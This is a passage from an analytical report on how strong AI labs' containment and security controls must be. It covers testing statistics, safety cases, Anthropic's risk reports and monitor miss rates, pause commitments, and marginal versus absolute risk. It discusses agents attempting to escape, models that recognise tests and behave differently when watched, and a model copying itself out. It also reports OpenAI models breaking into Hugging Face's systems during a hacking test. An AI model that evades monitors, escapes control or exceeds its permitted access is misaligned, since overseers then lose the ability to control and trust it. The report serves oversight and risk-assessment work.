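The effects of capability multiply, which can make the requirement rise steeply, but each effect can also be offset. If society gets better at defending itself, the chance of harm after a theft rises more slowly. In the earlier example, attempts and harm each rose tenfold, so the requirement rose a hundredfold. If better defences prevented four-fifths of the harm, the requirement would rise only 20-fold.

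Google relies on this argument for cyberattacks. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model with strong hacking skills, but recommends only level 2+ because it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. The argument is plausible because defenders can use the same model to find flaws and fix them. But a thief can use a stolen model immediately, while hospitals and power companies may take months to install the fixes. The lower level is justified only if defenders get the model well before thieves do and can fix the flaws it finds.

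Google recommends level 2+ against chemical and biological weapons for a different reason. It concedes that defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, but argues that the people the model would help most probably lack the skill to steal it. However, somebody else could steal the model and then sell or publish it. A state's hackers, for example, might let the weights leak even if they had no interest in making a virus themselves. The required strength depends on everyone who might steal the model or later obtain it, so Google's argument doesn't justify the lower level.

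AI can also strengthen the controls. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so safeguards could improve as models become more capable. If each new generation made the controls ten times stronger at no extra cost, a hundredfold rise in the requirement would leave only a tenfold shortfall. But attackers can use AI too, and a monitor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same problems the agent does, as happened in Anthropic's review of its own incident. A developer should count this improvement only after measuring it.

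Containing a system more strictly than necessary has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. The company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It also warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, so excessive controls can make other people less safe. They can also delay safety research, which is why OpenAI moved that work to its new, more secure environments first.

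Google cites "costs to innovation" as a reason for recommending lower levels of security, but under Britain's ALARP rule, cost doesn't justify exceeding the upper limit on risk. If a company thinks the minimum security level is too expensive, it should argue openly for a higher tolerable risk. Factoring cost into the choice of security level hides how much extra risk the company is accepting.

The case for raising the requirement steeply is strongest for models that could help to make biological weapons or automate AI research. Defences against biological weapons are slow, and a thief could use a model that automates AI research to build something even more dangerous. Theft is also irreversible, while a company can relax controls that turn out to be excessive. A gentler rise could be enough for models that could help with cyberattacks, once there is evidence that defenders are keeping up.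 The requirement for agents should depend on both their capability and the measured rate of escape attempts, so a developer with strong evidence that its newer models try to escape less often could justify a smaller increase.

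## Testing whether controls reach the required strength

In the theft example, the controls may fail in at most 1 in 1,000 serious attempts. Showing that they meet this requirement is much harder than stating it, because failures that rare hardly ever appear in a test. A test without failures may mean that the controls are excellent or just that the test was too short.

### Three thousand clean trials

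If a control fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. If the requirement allows one failure in 1,000 attempts, a control that fails once in 500 still has a 14% chance of passing 1,000 trials in a row. A thousand clean trials therefore don't rule out a control that fails twice as often as allowed.

Statisticians usually want 95% confidence. They look for the failure probability at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

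(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a control goes through n independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure probability is at most about 3 in n, a result known as the rule of three. Showing with that confidence that the probability is at most 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

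If the control fails once during testing, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total, and if it fails twice, about 6,300. Most developers would rather repair the weakness, but a repair can introduce new faults, so they would have to restart the trials from zero.

The test is also hard to pass. A control that fails once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often still fails the test about a quarter of the time. A developer that wants to be fairly sure of passing needs controls far stronger than the requirement.

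A less demanding test is possible because the formula for required strength uses the average failure probability. If the tester thought every value of p equally likely beforehand, the average after n clean trials is 1 ÷ (n + 2), so about 1,000 clean trials would be enough. A developer that trusted its controls from the start would need even fewer. A regulator may therefore prefer the rule of three, because its result doesn't depend on how much anyone trusted the controls before testing.

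Running 3,000 trials is impractical for theft. At two serious attempts a year, real thieves would take 1,500 years to make that many. If a hired team needed two weeks for each realistic attempt, it would take about 115 years. AI agents are much easier to test, because a company can run thousands of automated trials in a few days.

### One in a billion

Testing whether a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would require three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies of the system continuously would still take 342 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, analyzed this problem and looked for a solution in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

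Butler and Finelli found that extrapolating from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults still takes far too much testing. Another method was to have separate teams write several versions of the same program, test each version moderately, and multiply their failure probabilities. But multiplying is correct only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible amount of testing can show that at such low failure rates.

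Layered containment has the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, a tester can support a failure rate of one in ten for each of three layers with 29 clean trials per layer, or 87 in total. If the layers fail independently, multiplying their rates gives the required 1 in 1,000. Showing that rate directly, without assuming independence, takes about 3,000 clean trials of the whole system.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two software reliability researchers, reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that a clean record is a poor basis for predicting much further ahead than the record itself goes back. For someone who starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing gets through another s hours with probability

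t ÷ (t + s).

A containment system that has run for one year without a failure therefore has an even chance of a second such year and a 10% chance of nine more. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice and models of how a system's parts fit together. Combining this evidence with testing let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but nowhere near a failure rate of one in a billion.

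Neither paper rules out that testing could show a failure probability as low as 1 in 1,000. Showing the stricter target of 1 in 40,000, from the example with five developers and four hazards, would take 120,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible only if the testing is automated.

### Attackers, updates and models that notice tests

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real attempts. Tests of containment rarely meet either condition.

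Running the same test many times adds little evidence. Suppose a company runs 3,000 trials of its agents, 100 in each of 30 environments. If one trial in an environment succeeds, other trials in that environment probably will too. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials count as about 275 independent ones, which support only the claim that the failure probability is at most about 1 in 92. If all the trials in each environment give the same result, the 3,000 trials count as 30 independent ones.

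Attackers look for weaknesses rather than choosing their attempts at random. If one of a building's 1,000 doors is unlocked, a tester who tries doors at random gets in once in 1,000 attempts on average, but a thief who can keep looking until he finds the unlocked door gets in every time. A measured failure rate therefore depends on the testers' skill and time as well as on the controls, and a company should report that skill and time along with the rate.

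Changes to the system also limit how much evidence a company can collect. A company that runs 100 trials a week and updates its agents' environment every month gets about 430 trials per version. If the controls hold in all of them, that supports a failure rate of at most about 1 in 140. The company can carry over some evidence from earlier versions if the change was small, but someone has to judge whether it was.

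AI agents that recognise tests make it harder to measure how often they try to escape. If a model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, 3,000 tests without an escape attempt include only 300 informative ones, which support an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the rate of attempts. The developer usually doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises. Anthropic argues that such awareness only partly undermines its tests of a model's behaviour. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, replies that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerous. This objection is strong because tests are meant to catch dangerous models, which have the most reason to behave differently when watched.

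Testers can partly avoid the problem by telling the model to escape if it can, which tests the barrier instead of the model's motives. The test still overstates the barrier's strength if the model holds back.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a large, well-designed test depends on an argument that connects its result to the real world, and the argument may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their main example. The overall risk is

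(risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is faulty × chance that it is faulty).

Take a claimed risk of one in a million, a 1% chance that the argument is faulty, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = about 0.0001.

The overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed risk. Almost all of it comes from the possible mistake, so if the developer improved its controls until the claimed risk was 1 in a billion, the overall risk would still be about 1 in 10,000.

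Experts do make such mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg give the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted because the designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

The same correction applies to a control's failure probability. Suppose 3,000 clean trials support a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000, but there is a 5% chance that the tests missed an important kind of attack, in which case the controls fail one time in ten. That possibility alone contributes 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 200, to the failure probability, which is five times the 1 in 1,000 limit.

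The method's weak point is its estimate of the risk if the argument is faulty, because that estimate is usually a guess. A faulty argument can still have a true conclusion, so finding an error in a safety analysis shouldn't cause much alarm if nobody had any reason to think the activity was dangerous. An error is more alarming when the analysis covers a valuable model that skilled thieves want to steal, because the risk without working controls is high.

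Adding a second, unrelated argument helps more than refining the first. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being faulty, and their faults are independent, the chance that both are faulty is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk in the first example then falls to about two in a million. But two arguments that rely on the same tests or the same team probably share some of their faults. A developer that has already included the chance of a faulty argument in its residual risk floor shouldn't add it again here.

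### What each kind of evidence can support

The table applies the rule of three where it can. The amounts of evidence are hypothetical and fairly generous.

| Evidence | Failure probability it supports |
|---|---|
| 30 independent break-in attempts by hired experts, all stopped | 1 in 10 |
| 60 serious attempts by real thieves across the industry, with no thefts | 1 in 20 |
| 3,000 independent escape tests of an agent, all contained | 1 in 1,000, for that model and those environments |
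| Audit that finds every required control in place | None without a separate estimate for those controls |
| Expert estimates | Perhaps 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, for familiar attackers |

In a penetration test, a company pays experts to attack its systems. One successful break-in reveals a weakness that the company can repair, so these tests are excellent for improving security, but they are much less useful for proving that a system is secure. Testers also work within time and legal limits that thieves ignore, so even an estimated 1 in 10 chance of a break-in may be too low.

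Incident records are useful because the attackers are real. But a company that knows of no thefts can't tell how many attempts it has stopped, or whether it missed a theft. Even if six attempts on a company all seemed unsuccessful, its controls could still fail almost 40% of the time. Records on agents are much larger because a company can log everything its agents do, but it still has to recognise an escape in the logs.

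An audit against a security level shows that the controls exist and that staff use them, so it covers mistakes that a test of the controls would miss, such as the open internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. How much of the time a control is on matters as well as how strong it is. If an attempt is equally likely at any moment, a control that must fail at most once in 1,000 attempts can be off for no more than about nine hours a year, even if it works perfectly the rest of the time.

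Real gaps can last much longer than nine hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports one that lasted eleven months. Those filters guard against misuse rather than theft, but the same arithmetic applies, because tests of a filter give no information about traffic that never passed through it.

Experts can estimate the probability of almost anything, including state attacks that no tester could imitate, but their estimates are hard to check. Finding out whether an expert's "1 in 1,000" is accurate would require thousands of similar judgements and their outcomes. Jackson and colleagues still count validation among the open questions in AI risk modelling. Expert estimates are most useful where nobody can run a test, as long as the developer includes the estimates' uncertainty in the calculation.

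For theft, the available evidence can support a failure probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. A claim of 1 in 1,000 has to rely on multiplying the failure probabilities of several layers, so it needs an argument that the layers fail independently.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. The main claim comes first, followed by the narrower claims that support it and the evidence for each.

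Clymer and colleagues sort the safety arguments an AI developer could make into four groups: its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, its controls would prevent one, the system can be trusted, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Containment is part of the control argument. It becomes more important as models get too capable for a developer to argue that they couldn't do serious harm.

A safety case for the theft example would need at least these claims:

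- Thieves make no more than two serious attempts a year.
- The attacks in the tests resemble the ones thieves would use.
- Each layer fails no more than one time in ten.
- The layers fail independently.
- The controls are switched on for all but a few hours a year.

If the five claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 77%. The developer would have to explain what happens in the other 23% of cases. If the controls fail 5% of the time when at least one claim is false, those cases alone add more than 1 in 100 to the overall probability of failure.

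A safety case is useful mainly because it lets a critic see which claim is weakest and how much depends on it, but it can't make weak evidence strong. In this example, the reader would immediately ask how the developer knows that the layers are independent, which they might never think to ask if they saw only a list of controls.

A weakness of the format is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A reviewer should therefore try to argue that it is unsafe, and someone other than the developer should decide whether the safety argument succeeds.

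### From a list of controls to a risk rating

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the evidence a leading company offered when it first applied its stronger ASL-3 protections to a model, in May 2025. The company aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders counted as attackers, but hackers working for a state counted only if their attacks were not targeted.

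Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls, outside audits of an early design, several security certifications, and simulated attacks by its own testers. It also said that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. These are all evidence of effort, and some are evidence of quality, but none shows how often the controls would fail. The phrase "most attackers" doesn't give a failure rate either, and in the earlier example nearly all the thefts came from a state's rare attempts. Anthropic did say it was not claiming "total assurance".

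Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic says each report must analyse residual risk in absolute terms and explain whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of the series, expresses residual risk in words. Anthropic rated the risk from its models as "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by a model and for known chemical or biological weapons, "very low" for automated research, and "low", with substantial uncertainty, for new weapons. The report treats theft of model weights mainly as a route to weapons, and Anthropic judged such theft very challenging for most attackers. An appendix on the security of the weights describes ten notable controls but doesn't estimate how often they would fail.

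Anthropic did publish a number for another safeguard. It had predicted that widely known, highly effective ways around its bioweapon filters would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. In February it reported that it knew of no such day in over six months, although fixing the weaknesses that testers reported privately had taken longer than hoped. Allowing the filters to be ineffective on that many days is not a strict standard, but unlike the phrase "very challenging", the prediction can be compared with what happened.

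The same report gives test results for a monitor, a Claude model that looks for harmful actions by the company's coding agents. The last column shows the highest miss rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

| Test material | Harmful cases caught | Possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic examples of subtle attacks | 91% of 187 | 13% |
| Examples from the UK AI Security Institute | All 37 | 8% |
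| Examples from Apollo Research scholars | 98% of 46 | 10% |
| Real transcripts, edited by hand | All 5 | 45% |

A 100% detection rate in 37 trials supports only the claim that the monitor's miss rate is no more than about 1 in 13. As a layer of protection, the monitor could be credited with reducing risk by a factor of about ten at most.

Even that would be generous, because the tests covered only the first stage, the monitor. In real use the monitor flagged about 10,000 cases a week, and another model removed the common false alarms. A researcher then read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. For most employees, the monitor also checked only a sample of their agents' actions, at least 10%. Anthropic describes the evaluation as an early pilot, and outsiders can find these gaps because it published the details.

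### What outside reviewers disputed

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined a finding in the February report that rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because it was small, its questions were too coarse, and people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it.

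Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. A regulator that approves a system on the basis of a company's report needs the report itself to show that the risk is low, even if the risk is in fact low.

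METR (2026) had raised a related problem in March, in its review of a separate Anthropic report on sabotage. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, or how likely it would be to notice a misaligned model. If an assessment would catch only half of dangerous models, a clean result at most halves the odds that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic's own risk ratings have risen since then. In April, it rated the risk from its Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low"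 in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

The August report is closer to a safety case than its predecessor. According to thezvi, it breaks the risk into the probability of a dangerous kind of misalignment, the harm that would follow, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It then defends numbered claims about these quantities, including that current models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

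Anthropic concluded that its claims implied a very low risk from the forms of misalignment it had analysed, but raised the rating to "low" because of its uncertainty. Raising the rating was the right direction in which to correct for the possibility that its argument was faulty, but nobody can check whether the correction is large enough, because Anthropic quantified neither the original risk nor the adjustment.

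Thezvi accepts several of the claims about present models but objects to how Anthropic uses its list of eight routes to catastrophe. Having an answer for every route on a list is weak evidence about routes nobody thought of. Thezvi also doubts that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out, and that the company would notice if one did, since it overlooked real intrusions during its own tests. The last objection is hard to answer because much of Anthropic's case depends on not having seen signs of serious misalignment.

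Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The company decides whether a report meets those conditions. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report. Reviews that cover several companies are starting to appear, such as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

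### Should companies publish numbers?

MIRI's critics examined five companies' frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and complained that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or pointed to a process for estimating it. They argue that this suggests more confidence than the companies have earned. If a framework covers only the risks its writers identified, the company is implicitly accepting the rest. Tests that find no dangerous capability can't establish that it is absent, because the testers may have failed to elicit it.

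The critics want companies to put a number on their uncertainty "even if that number is itself a guess". They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would stop. They say that publishing an AI company's estimate has served its purpose if outsiders then attack the number.

Numerical risk estimates can look more reliable than they are. A figure of 1 in 10,000 may be the product of three guesses, and readers will remember it without the guesses. A company under commercial pressure can also adjust its assumptions until the estimate falls below the limit.

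Koessler and colleagues observe, however, that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" whenever they decide to train or release a model. A company that releases a system might, for example, be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon, whether or not it writes down that figure. Koessler and colleagues also note that regulators in other industries very rarely set risk limits in words alone.

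Verbal risk ratings can also mislead. Anthropic writes in its policy log that the Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the overall ratings in the February report are verbal. One reader could take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000, and another could take it to mean 1 in a million. When the rating changed to "low" in August, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic thought the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

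The critics have the better argument, provided that companies publish ranges and the evidence behind them. A statement such as "between 1 in 50 and 1 in 2,000 attempts, based mainly on expert judgement" would avoid false precision and show that the controls might miss a requirement of 1 in 1,000. A company that prefers words could define them, for instance by using "very low" only for risks below 1 in 10,000 a year. Reviewers such as METR could then dispute the size of the risk as well as the reasoning.

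## Deciding what to do when the required strength cannot be reached

Campos and colleagues say that a developer whose controls are too weak must stop development until the controls are strong enough. Other measures can also bring a system back within its risk limit, and they change different parts of the calculation.

### Six responses to a shortfall

In the theft example, thieves make two serious attempts a year, each theft has a 5% chance of leading to a catastrophe, and the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. The controls may therefore fail in at most 1 in 1,000 attempts. Suppose the best the developer can manage is 1 in 200. The risk is then

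2 × 0.05 ÷ 200 = 0.0005,

or 5 in 10,000 a year, which is five times the limit. The table shows what each response would have to achieve.

| Response | What it changes | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development | Whether the model exists | Not training the model, or deleting its weights |
| Limit capability | Attempts, and harm after a failure | A 1% chance of catastrophe after a theft instead of 5% |
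| Limit access or use | Opportunities for the controls to fail | For agents, 200,000 tasks a year instead of a million |
| Delay until controls improve | Failure probability | 1 in 1,000 attempts instead of 1 in 200 |
| Raise the tolerable limit | The limit | 1 in 2,000 a year instead of 1 in 10,000 |
| Count only marginal risk | Which harm counts | Evidence that a theft would add only one percentage point to the existing risk |

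Raising the limit or counting only marginal risk does not reduce the danger. Either may be justified, but both change the standard that the developer could not meet. If a regulator set the limit, the developer should not raise it alone.

The response also has to suit the hazard. Postponing a release protects against misuse by customers but does little to prevent theft, because the weights are already on the developer's servers. Cancelling the next training run doesn't protect models that have already been trained either.

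A delay helps only if the controls improve enough in the meantime. If the failure probability halves every six months, a fivefold gap takes about 14 months to close, and a delay of six weeks would reduce the failure probability by only about 15%. To close the gap in six weeks, the developer would have to halve the failure probability every 18 days. If the risk that no control removes exceeds the limit, waiting for better controls won't help.

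### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's policy used to resemble Campos and colleagues' rule. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the company's earlier description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". The commitment set a limit on absolute risk, whatever competitors did, and implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet that limit.

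Version 3.0 removed that language. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moved the most demanding security measures into the recommendations. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

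When it announced the new version, Anthropic also cited a "zone of ambiguity" around its capability thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that models crossing its thresholds would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the ambiguous results persuaded few people.

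Some of the security Anthropic might eventually need was also more than one company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5, protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations, was "currently not possible". It could have kept its old promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

Version 3.0 makes some commitments depend on competitors. All but one apply only to "highly capable" models, which can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or have dramatically accelerated AI progress. The commitment to adopt better safeguards applies more generally.

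| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models clearly have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay as needed |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
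| A competitor with weak safeguards is close behind or ahead | None |

The last row is an inference from what the policy leaves out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the situation in that row the most likely. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he presumes that Anthropic would proceed as long as it thought its safeguards were sufficiently better than the competitor's.

Later versions have not restored the old commitment. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the table doesn't cover. Version 3.4 was still the newest listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

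Version 3.4 also narrowed the definition of a highly capable model, which a model must meet before the commitments to delay apply. A model doesn't meet the part about acceleration if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them but the overall rate is constant or slowing. Anthropic reasons that the trend might then continue without speeding up.

That point may be close. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Anthropic's definition requires overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, so METR's estimate doesn't settle whether a model has met it.

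### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic's argument depends on how much risk would move to other developers. Suppose developer A's controls fail in 1 in 200 attempts at theft and developer B's in 1 in 20, and that the two companies' models would be equally dangerous if stolen. If A doesn't train its model, nobody can steal it, but some of the thieves may try to steal B's instead, and each attempt there is ten times more likely to succeed. A's pause increases the total risk if more than one in ten of the attempts on A move to B.

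On those figures, it wouldn't take much for a pause to backfire. But thieves who would accept either model should already be attacking B, since it is the easier target. Those still attacking A presumably want A's model in particular, so they may not switch. The argument that a pause could backfire is stronger for agents that escape, because customers who need an agent can easily buy one from B.

Anthropic doesn't estimate how much risk would move. The calculation also leaves out the effects Anthropic stresses most, such as losing the ability to do safety research, and a possible benefit of pausing. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted action on the collective problem.

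Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first. They mainly worried that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They thought breaking a clear promise would have brought public scrutiny that Anthropic won't face if it publishes a report acknowledging an unacceptable risk and justifying deployment anyway. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency measures.

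They became more positive partly because the old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second version broadened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did worse, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs too or if it has a clear lead.

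Williams and Freund also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and would rather it be honest about this than make a promise it would not keep. They note that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. But they think Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. They add that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

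Mowshowitz is much more critical. He objects mainly that the policy contains no check that a model must pass before release. The old safety levels were meant to force Anthropic to take expensive measures or admit that it hadn't. Now it only has to satisfy itself that its argument is good. Mowshowitz also fears that the company will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause, and then may not consider pausing even when it should.

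Anthropic has a good case against promising to pause alone for as long as it takes, but that case doesn't rule out a short pause. A developer with a three-month lead could commit to stopping for up to three months whenever its controls fall short, and then explain publicly what it will do next. Competitors would have little time to overtake it, and the commitment would require the developer to remain able to stop.

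### Matching other companies' security

Google also takes competitors into account, but this can lower its security. It can accept security below the RAND level it recommends if that security matches or exceeds what other companies apply to models with similar capabilities or risks.

Google may also lower its security recommendation for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. It argues that more security would then bring little benefit, and that its recommendations are of limited use unless the whole field follows them.

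A developer that matches a competitor's security can still add substantial risk. Suppose Google and one competitor have equally dangerous models, each with a 1% chance of being stolen each year. The chance that at least one is stolen is about 2%, and half of that comes from Google. If Google cut its own chance to 0.1%, the total would fall to about 1.1%, even if the competitor changed nothing. Google's security would stop mattering only once the competitor's model had been published, or stolen and passed around.

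If several companies used the same clause, their security could settle at the level of the weakest, even if no one had decided that this was enough. Anthropic's commitment to adopt better safeguards works in the opposite direction, because its benchmark is competitors that do more. Google's clause only permits weaker security, and Google says its overall security may commonly exceed the recommended levels. But a regulator that wanted a minimum strength couldn't rely on a framework that lets the minimum fall when another company's security is poor.

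### Ten releases that each add 10%

Absolute risk is the total risk from one system or from all systems. Marginal risk is the risk that a particular system adds to what others already pose. Marginal risk depends on the baseline, which is the situation the system is compared with.

Suppose the total risk from AI starts at half the tolerable limit, and companies release ten models in succession. Each model adds 10% to the risk that exists when it is released.

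| Release | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start | Total risk as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 55% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 10% | 61% | 81% |
| 7 | 10% | 95% | 97% |
| 8 | 10% | 114% | 107% |
| 10 | 10% | 159% | 130% |

After ten releases the risk has risen by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6. If companies compare each model with those already available, the baseline rises with each release and every release looks equally harmless. The eighth takes the total over the limit, but its developer can truthfully say that it raised the risk by the same factor as the seventh. At one release every two months, the pace Mowshowitz mentions, all ten would take less than two years.

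With a fixed baseline, companies compare every model with the same starting point. If they allowed a rise of at most 25% above it, they would stop before the third release. It would be even better for regulators to limit the total risk directly, because a fixed baseline does not protect anyone if the risk was already too high at the start.

Google and Anthropic both measure some capabilities against fixed baselines. Google measures how much harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's latest release therefore doesn't make either company's models count as less dangerous, but it can still affect how much protection the companies require.

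### When marginal risk is the right measure

Marginal reasoning is correct when the danger already exists and the developer can't reduce it. Suppose anyone can download a model that is as dangerous as the one a developer wants to protect. Nobody can recall all the copies, so the theft of a second model would add very little. If it added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe instead of 5, the required reduction in the theft example would be

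2 × 0.001 ÷ 0.0001 = 20,

and the controls could fail in 1 in 20 attempts instead of 1 in 1,000. Insisting on 1 in 1,000 would waste money that could pay for better defences in hospitals and power stations. It could even increase the risk, if the expense kept a safer model off the market and customers used the downloadable one.

The developer has to show that the other model is as dangerous, including when someone equips it with better tools, and that thieves can get that model. Access to a competitor's model through a monitored service isn't equivalent to having the weights, because the competitor can still block dangerous requests or close an account.

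Even a correct estimate of marginal risk doesn't show whether the total risk is tolerable. It shows how much a developer's decision would change that total, which is what the developer needs to know if it can't influence anyone else. In the example of ten releases, a regulator who looked only at marginal risk would never find a reason to act.

Anthropic's policy includes some protection against misuse of marginal reasoning. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. If marginal reasoning plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, which normally needs only two executives' approval. If Anthropic also considers the industry-wide risk high, it must compare its safeguards with competitors' and explain what it has done to encourage regulation.

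Mowshowitz welcomes the extra approvals but would require them for any substantial increase in capability. That seems right, because the people who would otherwise approve the report themselves also decide whether marginal reasoning played a "major" part. Williams and Freund point out a related danger in the old escape clause, which would give a company an incentive to find that its marginal risk was small so that it could avoid a pause.

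### What the companies did in 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking skills. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and for the test OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

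In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and suspended much of the work with Astra, which appeared to be reaching the Critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.

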